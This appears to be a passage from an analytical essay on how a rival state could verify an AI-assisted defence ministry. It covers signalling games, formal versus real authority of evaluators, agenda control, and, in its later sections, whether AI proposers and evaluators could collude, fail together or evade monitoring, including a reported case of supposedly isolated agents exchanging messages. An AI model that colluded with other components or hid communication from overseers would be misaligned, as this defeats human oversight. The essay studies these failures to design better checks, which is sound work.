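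A penalty of that size is hard to find, and Patell and Guest's power shift problem makes it harder. The penalty must still look severe to a state that has since become far richer and stronger. Other countries can usually hold a state to its word because they will deal with it again, but a state with a decisive advantage may no longer care how they treat it. Patell and Guest don't think the penalty would disappear, since a government might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a hostile one, but they doubt that this would be enough by itself.

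The type shift problem remains even if the penalty is right for the present government. If a restrained host has a probability p of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage, a neighbour that holds off expects to lose 40p, compared with 10 from going to war, so it will hold off only if p is at most 25%. In general, p must not exceed the loss from war divided by the loss from being overrun. Even with perfect proof of the present government's restraint, a neighbour would attack if it thought the next government had a 30% chance of being aggressive. Patell and Guest see continuous diplomacy as a partial remedy because it renews the assurances, and monthly inspections might help for the same reason.

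Yoder reaches a similar conclusion about rising states with a different argument. A weak state with hostile goals has good reason to cooperate, because revealing those goals would provoke opposition before it was strong enough to cope. In the early 2000s China had not yet shown much sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but some American observers noted that a hostile China would have behaved the same way while its economy grew. The United States responded with competitive hedging, short of war.

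### When imitation pays

Patell and Guest's separating cases assume that a trusted signal prevents the war for certain. A visit to the ministry would do less than that. If the chance of a preventive attack is 30% without inspections and 10% with them, opening up has removed 20 percentage points of risk. Call this reduction q. Let V be what an aggressive host later gains from exploiting its advantage, c the cost of the war it avoids, and K the cost of exposure. The aggressive host then does better by opening up whenever

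q × (V + c) > K.

The product on the left is the chance that opening up averts the attack, multiplied by what the host gains if it does. A restrained host gains nothing from exploiting its advantage, so it opens up when q × c > K. With the figures above, opening up is worth up to 12 to the aggressive host but only up to 2 to the restrained one.

If the loss from exposure is 1, both hosts will show their structure. If it is 5, only the aggressive host will, so a neighbour that treated accepting the loss as proof of sincerity would conclude the opposite of the truth. Above 12, neither will. These results assume that both hosts lose the same amount from exposure, which is roughly true of the role diagram and of secrets about ships and money.

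Exposure would cost an aggressive host more if it had something to hide, because it would bear the costs of secrecy that Yoder and Spaniel describe and risk the inspectors finding out. If this raised its total cost above 12 while a restrained host still paid less than 2, only restrained hosts would open up. The neighbour's choice between the 60% and 10% figures therefore depends largely on how hard it would be for the ministry to fake the process it shows.

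An aggressive host can also give up less by choosing what to disclose. Yoder describes a problem of issue ambiguity, in which a state with hostile goals will want others to think its cooperative behaviour concerns the matters they care about most. If the neighbour worries mainly about its land border, the host gives up little by showing a complete record of its planning for the strait, and that record may reassure the neighbour about the wrong thing.

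### How the rival's doubts change the result

The bleak result for sunk and installment costs depends on the assumption that everyone is sure the host will gain a decisive advantage. A neighbour with the doubts that Patell and Guest expect might choose differently.

In the example, the neighbour attacks if it puts its chance of being overrun above 25%. If it is certain that the host will gain the advantage, it attacks at its initial 40% estimate that the host is aggressive, and still attacks when an uninformative invitation lowers that estimate to 33%. If it gives the host only a 70% chance of gaining the advantage, the risk starts at 28%, and the same invitation lowers it to 23%, just enough to prevent the war. If it gives the host a 25% chance, the risk is 10% even without an invitation.

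Weak evidence thus matters most to a neighbour close to its threshold, and outsiders are unlikely to know when a neighbour is that close. The calculation also treats the host's intentions as independent of its prospects. If the type shift problem grows worse as dominance comes closer, a neighbour that hears of a breakthrough in the host's laboratories may need to raise its estimates of both the host's prospects of dominance and its hostile intent.

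The host's own doubts also help. An aggressive host that gives itself only a one in four chance of a decisive advantage should value the prospect at 12.5, not 50. The largest loss it would accept to look peaceful then falls from 12 to 4.5, so a smaller burden of concealment is enough to make it give up the pretence. But a restrained host would still accept a loss of no more than 2.

The neighbour may also need the assurance to last only a few years, because it expects to catch up by then or thinks the host's advantage is temporary for some other reason. And some aggressive states are too impatient to imitate a restrained one. Yoder notes that in models of reassurance, the greediest states repeatedly prefer to pursue their aims at once, even when this provokes opposition. A host like that would probably refuse the inspectors and take the islets now, but the hosts that admit inspectors would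 still include the more patient aggressive ones.

### When a host refuses

A refusal also changes the neighbour's estimate. In the original figures, 80% of restrained hosts and 60% of aggressive ones would open up, so of 100 hosts, 12 restrained and 16 aggressive ones would refuse. A refusal therefore raises the estimated chance that a host is aggressive from 40% to 57%. If only 10% of aggressive hosts would open up, an acceptance is more reassuring, but a refusal raises the estimate to 75%.

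In separate papers of 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a general reason for reading silence as bad news. They considered a seller who knows the quality of his goods and can prove it, and who may stay silent but cannot lie. Suppose, similarly, that ten hosts have files that would earn reassurance scores from 1 to 10. If all of them stayed silent, the neighbour would give each the average, 5.5. The hosts with scores from 6 to 10 would therefore do better by showing their files. The neighbour would then know that the remaining hosts scored 5 or less, and would give them an average of 3. Hosts 4 and 5 would show their files next, followed by host 3 and then host 2. Only the worst host would stay silent, and the neighbour could infer its score.

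The argument assumes that disclosure is harmless to the host, but in defence planning even a restrained state has secrets to keep. Suppose every host loses three points on the same scale by opening up. Hosts 9 and 10 still open up at the start, and host 8 follows when the average for silent hosts falls to 4.5. That average then drops to 4, which is also what host 7 would get by opening its files, so it gains nothing by doing so. Seven of the ten hosts stay silent, including some with fairly reassuring files. The neighbour can still infer that a silent host is probably worse than an open one, but no longer that it is the worst.

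A restrained state may also have more to lose than an aggressive one. Yoder argues that reassuring signals often make even an honest sender more vulnerable, to the receiver or to third parties, which makes honest states reluctant to send them. A weak host facing a strong neighbour might refuse inspection because its plans would reveal how little it could do if the neighbour attacked. If, in the Bayesian example, the share of restrained hosts that would open up falls from 80% to 30% while the aggressive share stays at 10%, a refusal raises the estimate of aggression only from 40% to 46%.

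A state may even refuse to show its structure in order to hide weakness. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, modelled a small power that can refuse arms inspections by a big power that suspects it of developing weapons of mass destruction. They found that the ambiguity substitutes for the weapons, so the small power has less incentive to build them. A state that refuses may therefore have no such weapons. Refusing is risky, because the hidden information can lead to damaging mistakes and ambiguity does not always protect the small power from attack. In the strait case, a ministry might refuse because its proposers had returned 60 plans and none of them worked.

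The Grossman and Milgrom argument also assumes that the host could disclose its structure if it wished and that the neighbour knows this. At present almost no host does so, restrained or not, so the neighbour can learn almost nothing about a host's restraint from its failure to volunteer. The neighbour would learn more if the host refused a specific offer that protected its military secrets and gave it equal access in return.

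### Drexler's test of hostile intent

Drexler makes a stronger claim about refusal in *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on steering great powers away from an AI arms race. If the other side rejects mutual security despite understanding that it is feasible, he writes, "this stance signals potential hostile intent." He believes advanced AI could let rivals all be secure at once by making it possible to build and verify weapons systems that are useful only for defence. Coercive cooperation is his name for pressuring an adversary towards such an arrangement, which would benefit both sides. He prefers to do this by warning where an arms race leads rather than by threatening punishment.

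He also names three possible obstacles to cooperation: a state may not understand that cooperation is feasible, its institutions may be organised around winning, and it may fear that an adversary will exploit any move towards cooperation. His condition that the state understands removes the first. A restrained state could still refuse because its generals had blocked the proposal or because it didn't trust the state that made it.

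His illustrative payoffs show how strong the trust problem is. Mutual cooperation gives each side 95. If one side cooperates while the other seeks domination, the cooperator loses 100 and the other gains 100. If both seek domination, each gets between -100 and 100. Suppose that last outcome averages zero, and a restrained state values dominating its rival at only 80. That state prefers mutual cooperation, but it does better by cooperating only if it is at least 87% sure that the other side will too. If it were 80% sure, it would refuse to cooperate even without any hostile aim.

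Drexler argues that verification would replace trust, since neither side could cheat its way to domination if each could check the other's forces. That is reasonable once verification works, but until then a state may refuse to show its structure because it doubts the inspectors' tools.

The neighbour also sees only the refusal, and has to guess whether the host understood the offer. If 80% of aggressive states and 30% of restrained ones would refuse an offer they understood, a refusal raises the estimated chance that the host is aggressive from 40% to 64%. If half the states of each kind don't understand the offer, and all of those refuse, the estimate rises only to 48%. Before drawing Drexler's conclusion, the neighbour would have to explain the proposal and listen to objections. Drexler allows for this with the word "potential", but he goes on to describe intensified military preparations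 as a natural response, which is a large step to take on a 64% estimate.

Mutual security in his sense also concerns forces and weapons. A host might accept inspection of its missiles but keep its planning closed, so refusing to show how five officials choose among 60 plans is weaker evidence of hostility than refusing mutual security.

Pressure also changes how much a host's acceptance reveals about its intentions. The more a host fears attack, the more it gains by opening up, and this is at least as true of aggressive hosts as of restrained ones. If the neighbour stations its fleet off the coast and demands to see the ministry's files, both kinds of host will probably agree, so the agreement will tell the neighbour almost nothing about their intentions. The neighbour would have to learn what it could from the process inside the ministry.

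## Formal and real authority in a chain of proposers, evaluators and selectors

The neighbour's inspectors are now inside the ministry. Under its rules, no ship may sail until the escalation evaluator has judged the plan and the officials have signed it. The rules give the evaluator and the officials the right to judge and sign plans, but don't determine how much the ships' movements depend on how they use that right.

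Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their example, shareholders have limited control over their board. Top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

### How a subordinate comes to decide

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with formal authority employs an agent to look for projects. The projects all look alike until somebody investigates, and some would be so bad that neither party would choose blindly. The agent has probability e of learning what every project is worth, and the principal has probability E. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because she expects to gain something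 from it and choosing by herself would risk a worse project. He then has real authority without formal authority.

Suppose the ministry's officials understand the plans well enough to make their own choice in one month out of ten, and the planning staff do in nine out of ten. The officials really decide in 10% of months, and the staff in (1 − 0.1) × 0.9, or 81%. In the remaining 9%, nobody knows enough to recommend anything. The officials' loss depends on how closely the two groups' aims agree. If the staff's favourite plan is worth on average 60% as much to the officials as their own favourite, the officials get 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.6, or about 59% of what they would get by choosing for themselves every month.

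In this account, officials who sign whatever reaches them are not necessarily deceiving a rival, because an official who cannot judge a plan may do well to sign it. Overwork and haste also lead officials to do this, and Aghion and Tirole show that a principal investigates less when a decision is urgent. They also find that some overload can benefit a firm, because subordinates search harder for good projects when the boss is unlikely to overrule them. The ministry can't justify overloading its officials this way, because its proposers will return 60 plans a month however often the officials overrule them.

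Formal authority can be useful even to someone who is uninformed. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one project would cause a real loss and the agent can prove what he knows, the principal can withhold approval until that project has been ruled out. Officials who know little about naval tactics could likewise refuse any plan that came without evidence that it was unlikely to start a war. This would exclude the worst plans, though it would not identify the best one. Evaluators are meant to supply that kind of evidence.

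The distinction between formal and real authority applies to AI components because it doesn't depend on what a component wants. An evaluator has formal authority if the declared structure requires its approval, and real authority if changing its verdict would change what the ministry does. When an evaluator, human or AI, has formal authority but little or no real authority, its approval is a formality.

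### Sensitivity and authority

Two numbers are enough to describe a simple check. Suppose the escalation evaluator passes or fails each plan that the officials are ready to sign. (Among 60 competing plans, each has only about a one in 60 chance of adoption, so even a powerful evaluator would barely change the chances of most of them.)

Sensitivity, S, is how much likelier the evaluator is to reject a plan that breaks the declared criteria than one that keeps them:

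S = P(reject | plan breaks the criteria) − P(reject | plan keeps them)

Authority, A, is how much likelier the ministry is to adopt a plan if somebody sets the verdict to "approve" rather than "reject":

A = P(adopt | verdict set to approve) − P(adopt | verdict set to reject)

The word "set" matters because the officials might dislike the same plans as the evaluator without ever opening its report. The ministry would then adopt most of the approved plans and few of the rejected ones, even though the verdicts had no effect. Measuring A therefore requires changing the verdict while keeping the plan the same, which is itself difficult in a working ministry.

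In the table below, two evaluators judge plans equally well, but the officials listen to only one of them.

| | Working evaluator | Decorative evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects plans that break the criteria | 90% | 90% |
| Rejects plans that keep the criteria | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity, S | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Officials adopt a plan it approves | 95% | 95% |
| Officials adopt a plan it rejects | 5% | 85% |
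| Authority, A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Plans that keep the criteria and go ahead | 86% | 94% |
| Plans that break the criteria and go ahead | 14% | 86% |
| Effect of the check | 0.72 | 0.08 |

With the working evaluator, a plan that breaks the criteria has a 14% chance of going ahead. Either the evaluator passes it by mistake and the officials adopt it (10% × 95%), or the evaluator rejects it and they adopt it anyway (90% × 5%). The bottom row is the difference between the two rows above it, and it equals S × A, which is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the working evaluator and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the decorative one. This is because a plan that the evaluator rejects with probability r goes ahead with probability 0.95 − rA, so the two kinds of plan differ in their chances of going ahead by the difference in r, which is S, times A.

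The two evaluators would write identical reports, so an inspector could not tell them apart by reading their criticisms. The product also measures only how well the ministry enforces its declared criteria, so a ministry that declared the invasion criteria described earlier could score 0.72 too.

The formula holds only if the verdict alone decides adoption. It can mislead badly if the officials care about some plans more than others. Suppose they follow the evaluator on ordinary patrols, with an authority of 0.9, but want the islets so much that they adopt 85% of the rule-breaking plans it rejects. Its authority over those plans is 0.1. Plans that keep the criteria and plans that break them then both go ahead 86% of the time, so the check has no effect. But if only one plan in 20 breaks the criteria, the evaluator's average authority is 0.86, and an inspector who multiplied that by 0.8 would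 estimate the check's effect at 0.69. Aghion and Tirole describe a related habit among managers, who build a reputation for leaving small matters alone and overruling subordinates on important ones. An inspector therefore needs to measure A on the plans the neighbour fears, rather than average it over all plans.

Authority also shrinks along a chain. The officials' signature is itself a verdict, which the fleet may or may not obey. If the evaluator's verdict shifts the chance of a signature by 0.9, and a signature shifts the chance that the ships sail by 0.9, the evaluator's authority over the ships is the product, 0.81. If the admirals mostly sail when they like, so that a signature shifts that chance by only 0.1, the evaluator's authority falls to 0.09 even though the evaluator hasn't changed.

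If the ministry's three evaluators usually agree and the officials follow the majority, changing one verdict seldom changes the decision. Each evaluator therefore seems to have almost no authority, and an inspector has to change all three verdicts at once to see that together they have a great deal.

### How a check becomes decoration

Evaluators can be decorative in several ways, and S and A do not detect all of them.

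| What goes wrong | Example at the ministry | Sensitivity | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officials ignore the evaluator | Its verdict arrives after the ships have left | Can be high | Near zero |
| The evaluator is uninformed | It reads a one-paragraph summary that leaves out the route | Near zero | Can be high |
| The proposer controls the evaluator | The planning staff rewrite its prompt whenever it rejects their favourite | Near zero for the staff's favourites | Can be high |
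| The options are nearly identical | All 60 plans put troops on the islets | Can be high | Can be high |

An evaluator may be strict but uninformed. If it rejects half of all plans regardless of content, it will approve the same share of bad plans as of good ones, even if officials always obey it. Aghion and Tirole suggest one cause of this ignorance. In their model, when aims differ sharply, a subordinate does better by withholding information from a superior who could overrule him. A planning staff that wants the islets has the same motive to leave things out of the summary.

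Control by the proposer is harder to notice, because the evaluator may be well informed and may correctly reject rule-breaking plans that nobody wanted. With AI components the control need not even be deliberate, since the ministry may use one model in both roles. (Whether such a model judges its own plans fairly is a question for experiments.)

The same failures can affect the officials. They may sign after the event, sign things they don't understand, or owe their jobs to the head of planning. Most awkwardly, they may choose freely and carefully among options that somebody else has already narrowed.

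### Power over the options

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed local referendums in which a school board or public agency proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. They assumed that this "agenda setter" wants to spend as much as it can. If voters reject the proposal, a fallback budget set by law applies, and the worse that fallback is for voters, the more the setter gains.

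Suppose the force in a ministry plan can range from 0 to 10, and the officials think 3 is right and dislike equal departures in either direction equally. If rejecting the plan means that last month's patrols continue at level 2, the officials will accept anything up to 4. If rejecting it means that the patrols stop and the level falls to 0, they will accept anything up to 6. In the second case, a head of planning who wants as much force as possible can propose 6 and get it, even though the officials can veto the plan, understand it and would all prefer half as much force.

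Romer and Rosenthal's example is a highway department that offers to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more the voters will approve, and if it is bad enough they approve a sum that every one of them would like to cut. For the same reason, the two economists doubted a reform then before the US Congress that would have made agencies justify their budgets from zero every few years, because legislators who could not let an agency's budget fall to zero might approve more than before.

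An inspector should therefore ask what happens in a month when the officials reject all 60 plans. If the existing patrols continue, the officials lose little by rejecting every plan and are in a strong position. If the strait goes unguarded, much of the power lies with whoever determines what the plans contain. Having 60 options does not help the officials if they all fall between 5.5 and 6. The officials would still reject 59 plans a month, so an inspector who counted rejections would overestimate their authority.

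An AI proposer may not prefer more force, but the person who writes the goal prompt or cuts the 60 plans to a shortlist may have strong preferences. Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter also has to know what the voters will accept. Here the officials are in the voters' position, and a year of their decisions would be a good guide to what they will accept.

Repeated votes do not necessarily help the officials. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who offers one proposal at a time against whichever policy is ahead, and who can adapt each proposal to the last vote. One of its examples is easy to apply to the ministry. The present patrols, Z, are ahead at the start. The head of planning most wants to occupy the islets, W, followed by plan X, plan Y and then Z. Two officials rank the options Z, W, X, Y from best to worst, two rank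 them X, Y, Z, W, and the fifth ranks them Y, Z, W, X. All five therefore prefer the present patrols to occupying the islets.

The head of planning proposes Y, which beats Z by three votes to two. Then he proposes X, which beats Y, and then W, which beats X. In three votes the officials have moved from Z to W, the one option they all like less than Z. Even officials who saw this coming would let Y pass. If they voted it down, he would have two rounds left, in which he could still take them from Z to X, and three of the five prefer W to X.

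Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the setter always gets her favourite policy if the choice is what they call manipulable, meaning that for every other policy there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. In standard models with multidimensional policies, this generally requires at least three dimensions. A ministry that weighs cost, legality and escalation has about three. The result also depends on a deadline, since earlier studies of the same kind of voting with no deadline found that endless chances to reconsider severely limit the setter. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter benefits from inventing a reason for a deadline if none exists. The inspectors might ask why the ministry's plan has to be ready each month, and whether the officials may reopen a decision after the deadline.

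### Why a low rejection rate proves little

Evaluators at the ministry could have real authority even if they rejected hardly any plans, because people who expect a rejection stop making the proposal. Political scientists call this anticipated reactions. Many inspectors would miss this and conclude that the evaluators had no influence.

The American president's veto is the best-studied example. Cameron's review essay *The Presidential Veto* separates the veto power from actual vetoes. Congress may change a bill because the president could reject it, so the power can shape laws without being used. Actual vetoes require both disagreement and some uncertainty. They happen when Congress somewhat misjudges what the president will accept, or when both sides gamble on whether Congress can override the veto. Presidents issued 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, affecting only about 2% of enactments.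 The rate was as high as 20% among very important enactments passed while the president's opponents controlled Congress.

Similar figures could appear at the ministry. Suppose that in the first month 20 of the 60 plans break the criteria. An evaluator with the error rates in the earlier table rejects 18 of those and four of the others, 22 in all. A year later the planners have learned what the evaluator rejects, and only one plan in 60 breaks the criteria. The evaluator now rejects about seven plans a month, most of them by mistake. One that rejected a tenth of all plans at random would reject six.

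Whether AI proposers anticipate the evaluator's verdicts depends on what information about past verdicts reaches them. The ministry might train them on plans that passed, put last month's criticisms in the prompt, or have an official reword the prompt after every rejection. If it does none of these, anticipation can't explain a low rejection rate, and the evaluator is either receiving unobjectionable plans or missing bad ones. The neighbour's inspectors can check whether the proposers receive such information, which gives them an advantage over scholars of the presidential veto. Cameron regards the lack of any president without a veto as the hardest obstacle to measuring the veto's effects. The ministry, however, could run its proposers for a month without any information about past verdicts, and the inspectors could see how different the plans were.

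A high rejection rate can also mislead. Most of President Truman's 180 regular vetoes struck down bills for the benefit of individuals, such as one for the relief of a minor's legal guardian. Truman also vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, one of the most important American labour laws of the century, and Congress overrode him. Cameron warns that trivial vetoes swamp the important ones in any simple count. He also describes bills that Congress passes to provoke a veto and embarrass the president. A host could similarly add a dozen reckless plans each month for its evaluators to reject in front of visitors.

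The response to a rejection is more revealing than the number of rejections. According to *Cameron*, adambrown.info's notes on Cameron's book about veto bargaining, Congress made some concession in 80% of the bills it passed again after a veto. At the ministry, the inspectors could compare each rejected plan with the next one on the same subject. If the planners kept resubmitting the same plan until somebody passed it, the rejections had only delayed it.

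Aghion and Tirole recommend counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, with a correction for the proposals that subordinates never make. They also suggest finding out whom people in the organisation try to win over. If naval officers lobby to soften the wording of the escalation evaluator's prompt, they evidently think the evaluator's verdicts matter.

### Central banks in law and in practice

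Central banks are supposed to restrain governments that want low interest rates before an election, and their formal authority is unusually easy to measure because it is written into law. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the laws of some 70 countries on criteria such as the governor's term of office, who sets monetary policy and how much the bank may lend to the government. In industrial countries, greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation. In developing countries, the legal score was almost useless for explaining inflation, and governor turnover was a much better guide. Argentine law gave governors a four-year term, but by custom they offered to resign when the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average.

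Frequent turnover suggests little real authority, because a governor's decision counts for less if a successor can soon reverse it. Long tenure, however, does not show that a governor has real authority. A governor who is meant to check the government may instead anticipate its reaction, never refuse it anything, and keep the job for 20 years without conflict or real authority.

Later researchers, including Garriga (2016) and Romelli (2022), have extended the legal coding to more countries and more recent reforms. Their work describes the law better, but practice still differs from the law.

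The revision history of each evaluator's prompt records the ministry's equivalent of turnover among central bank governors. A governor's dismissal is public, but a planner can replace an evaluator in a minute without causing any resignations. Inspectors should look for revisions made soon after the evaluator rejected a plan the staff wanted. Other revisions need more careful interpretation. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) found that high inflation itself makes a governor's dismissal more likely, so turnover can be a response to failure as well as a cause of it. Similarly, a ministry that rewrites an evaluator's prompt after the evaluator missed a dangerous plan may be doing its job.

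### Congress and the decision to use force

The US Constitution requires Congress to approve a formal war. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who starts a limited operation alone must report it within 48 hours and, unless Congress authorises it, end it within 60 days. Patell and Guest cite legal scholars who think Congress's authority has nevertheless eroded, and list some of the arguments presidents have used. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. In 2018 government lawyers concluded that strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration held that its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme needed no approval, which some members of Congress disputed.

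The executive narrowed the set of cases in which it had to ask Congress, without anyone repealing Congress's powers. If Congress has complete authority over the operations that come before it, but only one in ten does, its authority over the use of force averages 0.1, the same as the decorative evaluator's. An inspector at the ministry would need to know who decides what counts as a "plan". If the staff are allowed to call a landing a routine redeployment, the evaluators will never see it.

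Definitions can also go out of date. Patell and Guest discuss a 2014 bill, never enacted, that would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", meaning combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived weapons might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon.

Congress can object after an operation has begun, but by then the fallback has changed. Cameron notes that a president can act through government agencies and then use the veto to protect the new situation. In 2008 President Bush vetoed a ban on waterboarding that Congress had passed, and the practice remained available. In 2019 President Trump vetoed a resolution, passed by both houses, to end American involvement in the war in Yemen, and the Senate failed to override him. In both cases Congress voted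 against the policy and little changed, which is as close to a direct measurement of low authority as politics usually provides.

Congress may have more real authority than the operations in Libya, Syria and Iran suggest. Those were air strikes, and presidents may have kept them small partly because Congress would have objected to more. President George W. Bush did obtain a vote before he invaded Iraq. Congress may therefore keep considerable authority over large ground wars but little over air strikes. A rival would then be right to take some comfort from Congress if it expected a ground invasion, but not if it expected a missile attack.

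### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran an exercise costing about $250 million to try out new ways of fighting. A red team under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid using radio, then attacked the American fleet with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. The simulation recorded the loss of 16 ships. The controllers then restored the ships and continued the exercise.

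Van Riper described what followed as a fraud. He said the controllers ordered his side to switch on air-defence radars so that the Americans could destroy them, and stopped it from shooting at aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up command of the red team before the exercise ended and complained that it could no longer test anything.

The military's defenders pointed out that thousands of real troops were taking part on a fixed timetable, and that ending the exercise in its first days would have wasted it. They also argued that the simulation had placed the ships unrealistically close to shore and had not represented their defences properly. Senior officers denied that anyone had rigged the result. But Joint Forces Command conceded in its own report, released years later, that the controllers had restricted the red team so much that the ending was in effect scripted.

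Both accounts can be largely true. Restarting a game after an early defeat is reasonable if the players want to learn something else from the remaining days, and the first attack had already exposed a weakness. The red team's sensitivity was high if the simulation was fair to the ships, but once the restrictions were in place, the team had almost no authority over how the exercise ended.

Its authority over whether the armed forces adopted the methods on trial was a separate matter, and the two sides were really arguing about that. Van Riper feared that the command would present the scripted victory as proof that its ideas worked. A ministry that tests its plans against a red team could tell its rival equally little if it showed only who won. The inspectors would learn more from the plan the staff wrote after losing.

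## Whether the evaluators are independent of the proposers

Even well-informed evaluators whom the ministry's officials always obey can let a bad plan through if they overlook the same things as the proposers. This is a practical worry because, as Drexler notes, large models could fill any or all of the roles, and the ministry may be running a single model under four prompts.

Some separation remains even then. *Role Architectures* explains that a language model is usually run so that each task starts from the same fixed model, with no direct memory of earlier tasks. Software can also give the model opposed roles, such as proposer and critic. The escalation evaluator therefore need not know which plan the planning staff prefer. But a prompt doesn't change what the model learned in training. If training left it with a false idea of how the neighbour's coastguard reacts to an approach at night,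 the proposer will write plans that rely on that idea and the evaluator will find them sensible.

A second model from the same developer would have different weights but would probably have learned from much of the same data. Even models from different developers have learned from largely the same public text. Researchers have begun to measure how much independence a host gains from using different models. Drexler's argument, though, began from the fear that AI systems would conspire.

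### Whether the components could collude

Using one AI system to check another would be pointless if capable systems inevitably cooperated to deceive people. Drexler argues that collusion succeeds under some conditions and fails under others, and that the people who build a system choose most of those conditions. He made this argument in a section of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and later adapted it for the online essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. The table compares his conditions with those at the ministry.

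| Makes collusion easier | Makes it harder | At the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Three evaluators |
| It works even if some defect | It fails unless everyone joins | Depends on whether the officials act on a single objection |
| Similar participants | Different histories and opposed objectives | Perhaps one model under four prompts |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Unknown until somebody checks |
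| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions, little visible | A monthly cycle, perhaps with past verdicts in the prompt |
| Everyone knows all this | Participants lack this knowledge | Depends on what the prompts reveal |

Drexler thinks good engineering already favours the middle column. Designers who want reliable answers use competing proposers and varied critics, connect components only where necessary, and apply a fixed model to each problem without telling it about earlier ones. A component that does one bounded task and keeps no memory of it has no later chance to reciprocate another component's help. The ministry may have good reason to show its proposers last month's verdicts, so that they stop writing plans the evaluators will reject, but doing so creates the repeated decisions with visible actions that Drexler advises against.

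Variety among the critics matters more than their number. If a proposer hides a purpose in a plan and each critic has a 20% chance of exposing it, the chance that 20 independent critics all miss it is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. If the critics are 20 copies of one model that always react alike, the chance is still 80%.

Limiting communication between AI systems is also harder than declaring it limited. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a large scale. If the ministry's diagram shows no link between two systems, an inspector learns only that the designers intended there to be none.

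Some sceptics object that sufficiently capable systems would notice that they could all do better by cooperating, and would find a way to do so that the designers hadn't foreseen. In an online discussion, Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach calls for "something like a theorem", which nobody has supplied. He also has no theorem for his own view that deliberate diversity can almost guarantee that AI systems fail to align with one another. His demand is reasonable when researchers are deciding what to work on, but a neighbouring state within range of the ministry's ships has less reason to put the burden of proof on the sceptics.

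In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares objected to Drexler's earlier proposal to divide AI into separate services. He expects that either the services will be too limited to matter or one of them will have enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. Drexler replied that Soares had confused this proposal with the argument about collusion, which does not limit how intelligent the components are.

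That reply is convincing if several components of similar ability can check one another. It is weaker if one is far ahead of the rest, because critics that cannot follow a plan won't expose its flaws, however independent they are. Drexler's advice to reject poorly explained plans partly addresses this problem, but an inspector at the ministry should still ask whether the ministry uses its best model to write plans and a less capable one to judge them.

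Commenters on *The Open Agency Model* doubted that dividing a system into parts makes its goals easier to change. One pointed out that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, yet their goals can be hard to change. Another argued that even if every component did roughly what people wanted, the whole system would be under pressure to seek a larger budget. At the ministry, the planning staff and the fleet may both get more money in years when the strait looks dangerous.

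A footnote to Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* says that sensible plans always include plans for revising them, so accepting correction is part of the design. This only partly answers the question, because a ministry can revise its plans every month and pursue the same purpose for 20 years. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that groups of agents could develop goals that nobody can ascribe to any one of them. *Role Architectures* describes one way this could happen unintentionally, as people keep and spread the systems whose results appeal to them. If the planning staff influence which evaluators the ministry renews, the ones they like will tend to last. After enough renewals, the evaluators may suit the planners very well, although nobody set out to weaken them.

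### How often models fail together

Evaluators can make the same mistakes as the proposers without colluding with them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the second, where most questions had more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

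Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did models built on the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. A host that bought the best model from each of two suppliers might therefore get less independence than it expected. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

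These figures show which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. An evaluator that can only pass or reject a plan can be wrong about a bad plan only by passing it, so how often both models are wrong about the same plan matters more to the ministry. Tieman and Markou (2026) used a measure that includes this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They gave 38 models ten sets of test questions, five times each. For each pair of models, they took the occasions when at least one was wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then corrected for chance, so that 0 means no more shared failure than chance would produce and 1 means the most possible.

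They also looked for a way to predict shared failure from other behaviour. The models answered 100 open-ended questions repeatedly, and a compression program, like those that shrink computer files, compressed the answers of two models separately and then together. If both follow similar patterns, the program can use what it finds in one text to shorten the other. For texts x and y, with C for compressed length, the distance is

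(C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y).

If two texts compress to 100 and 120 units separately and 130 together, the distance is (130 − 100) ÷ 120, or 0.25. If they take 200 together, it is 0.83. Tieman and Markou repeated the comparison with the characters in random order to subtract the part of the distance due only to how often each character appeared.

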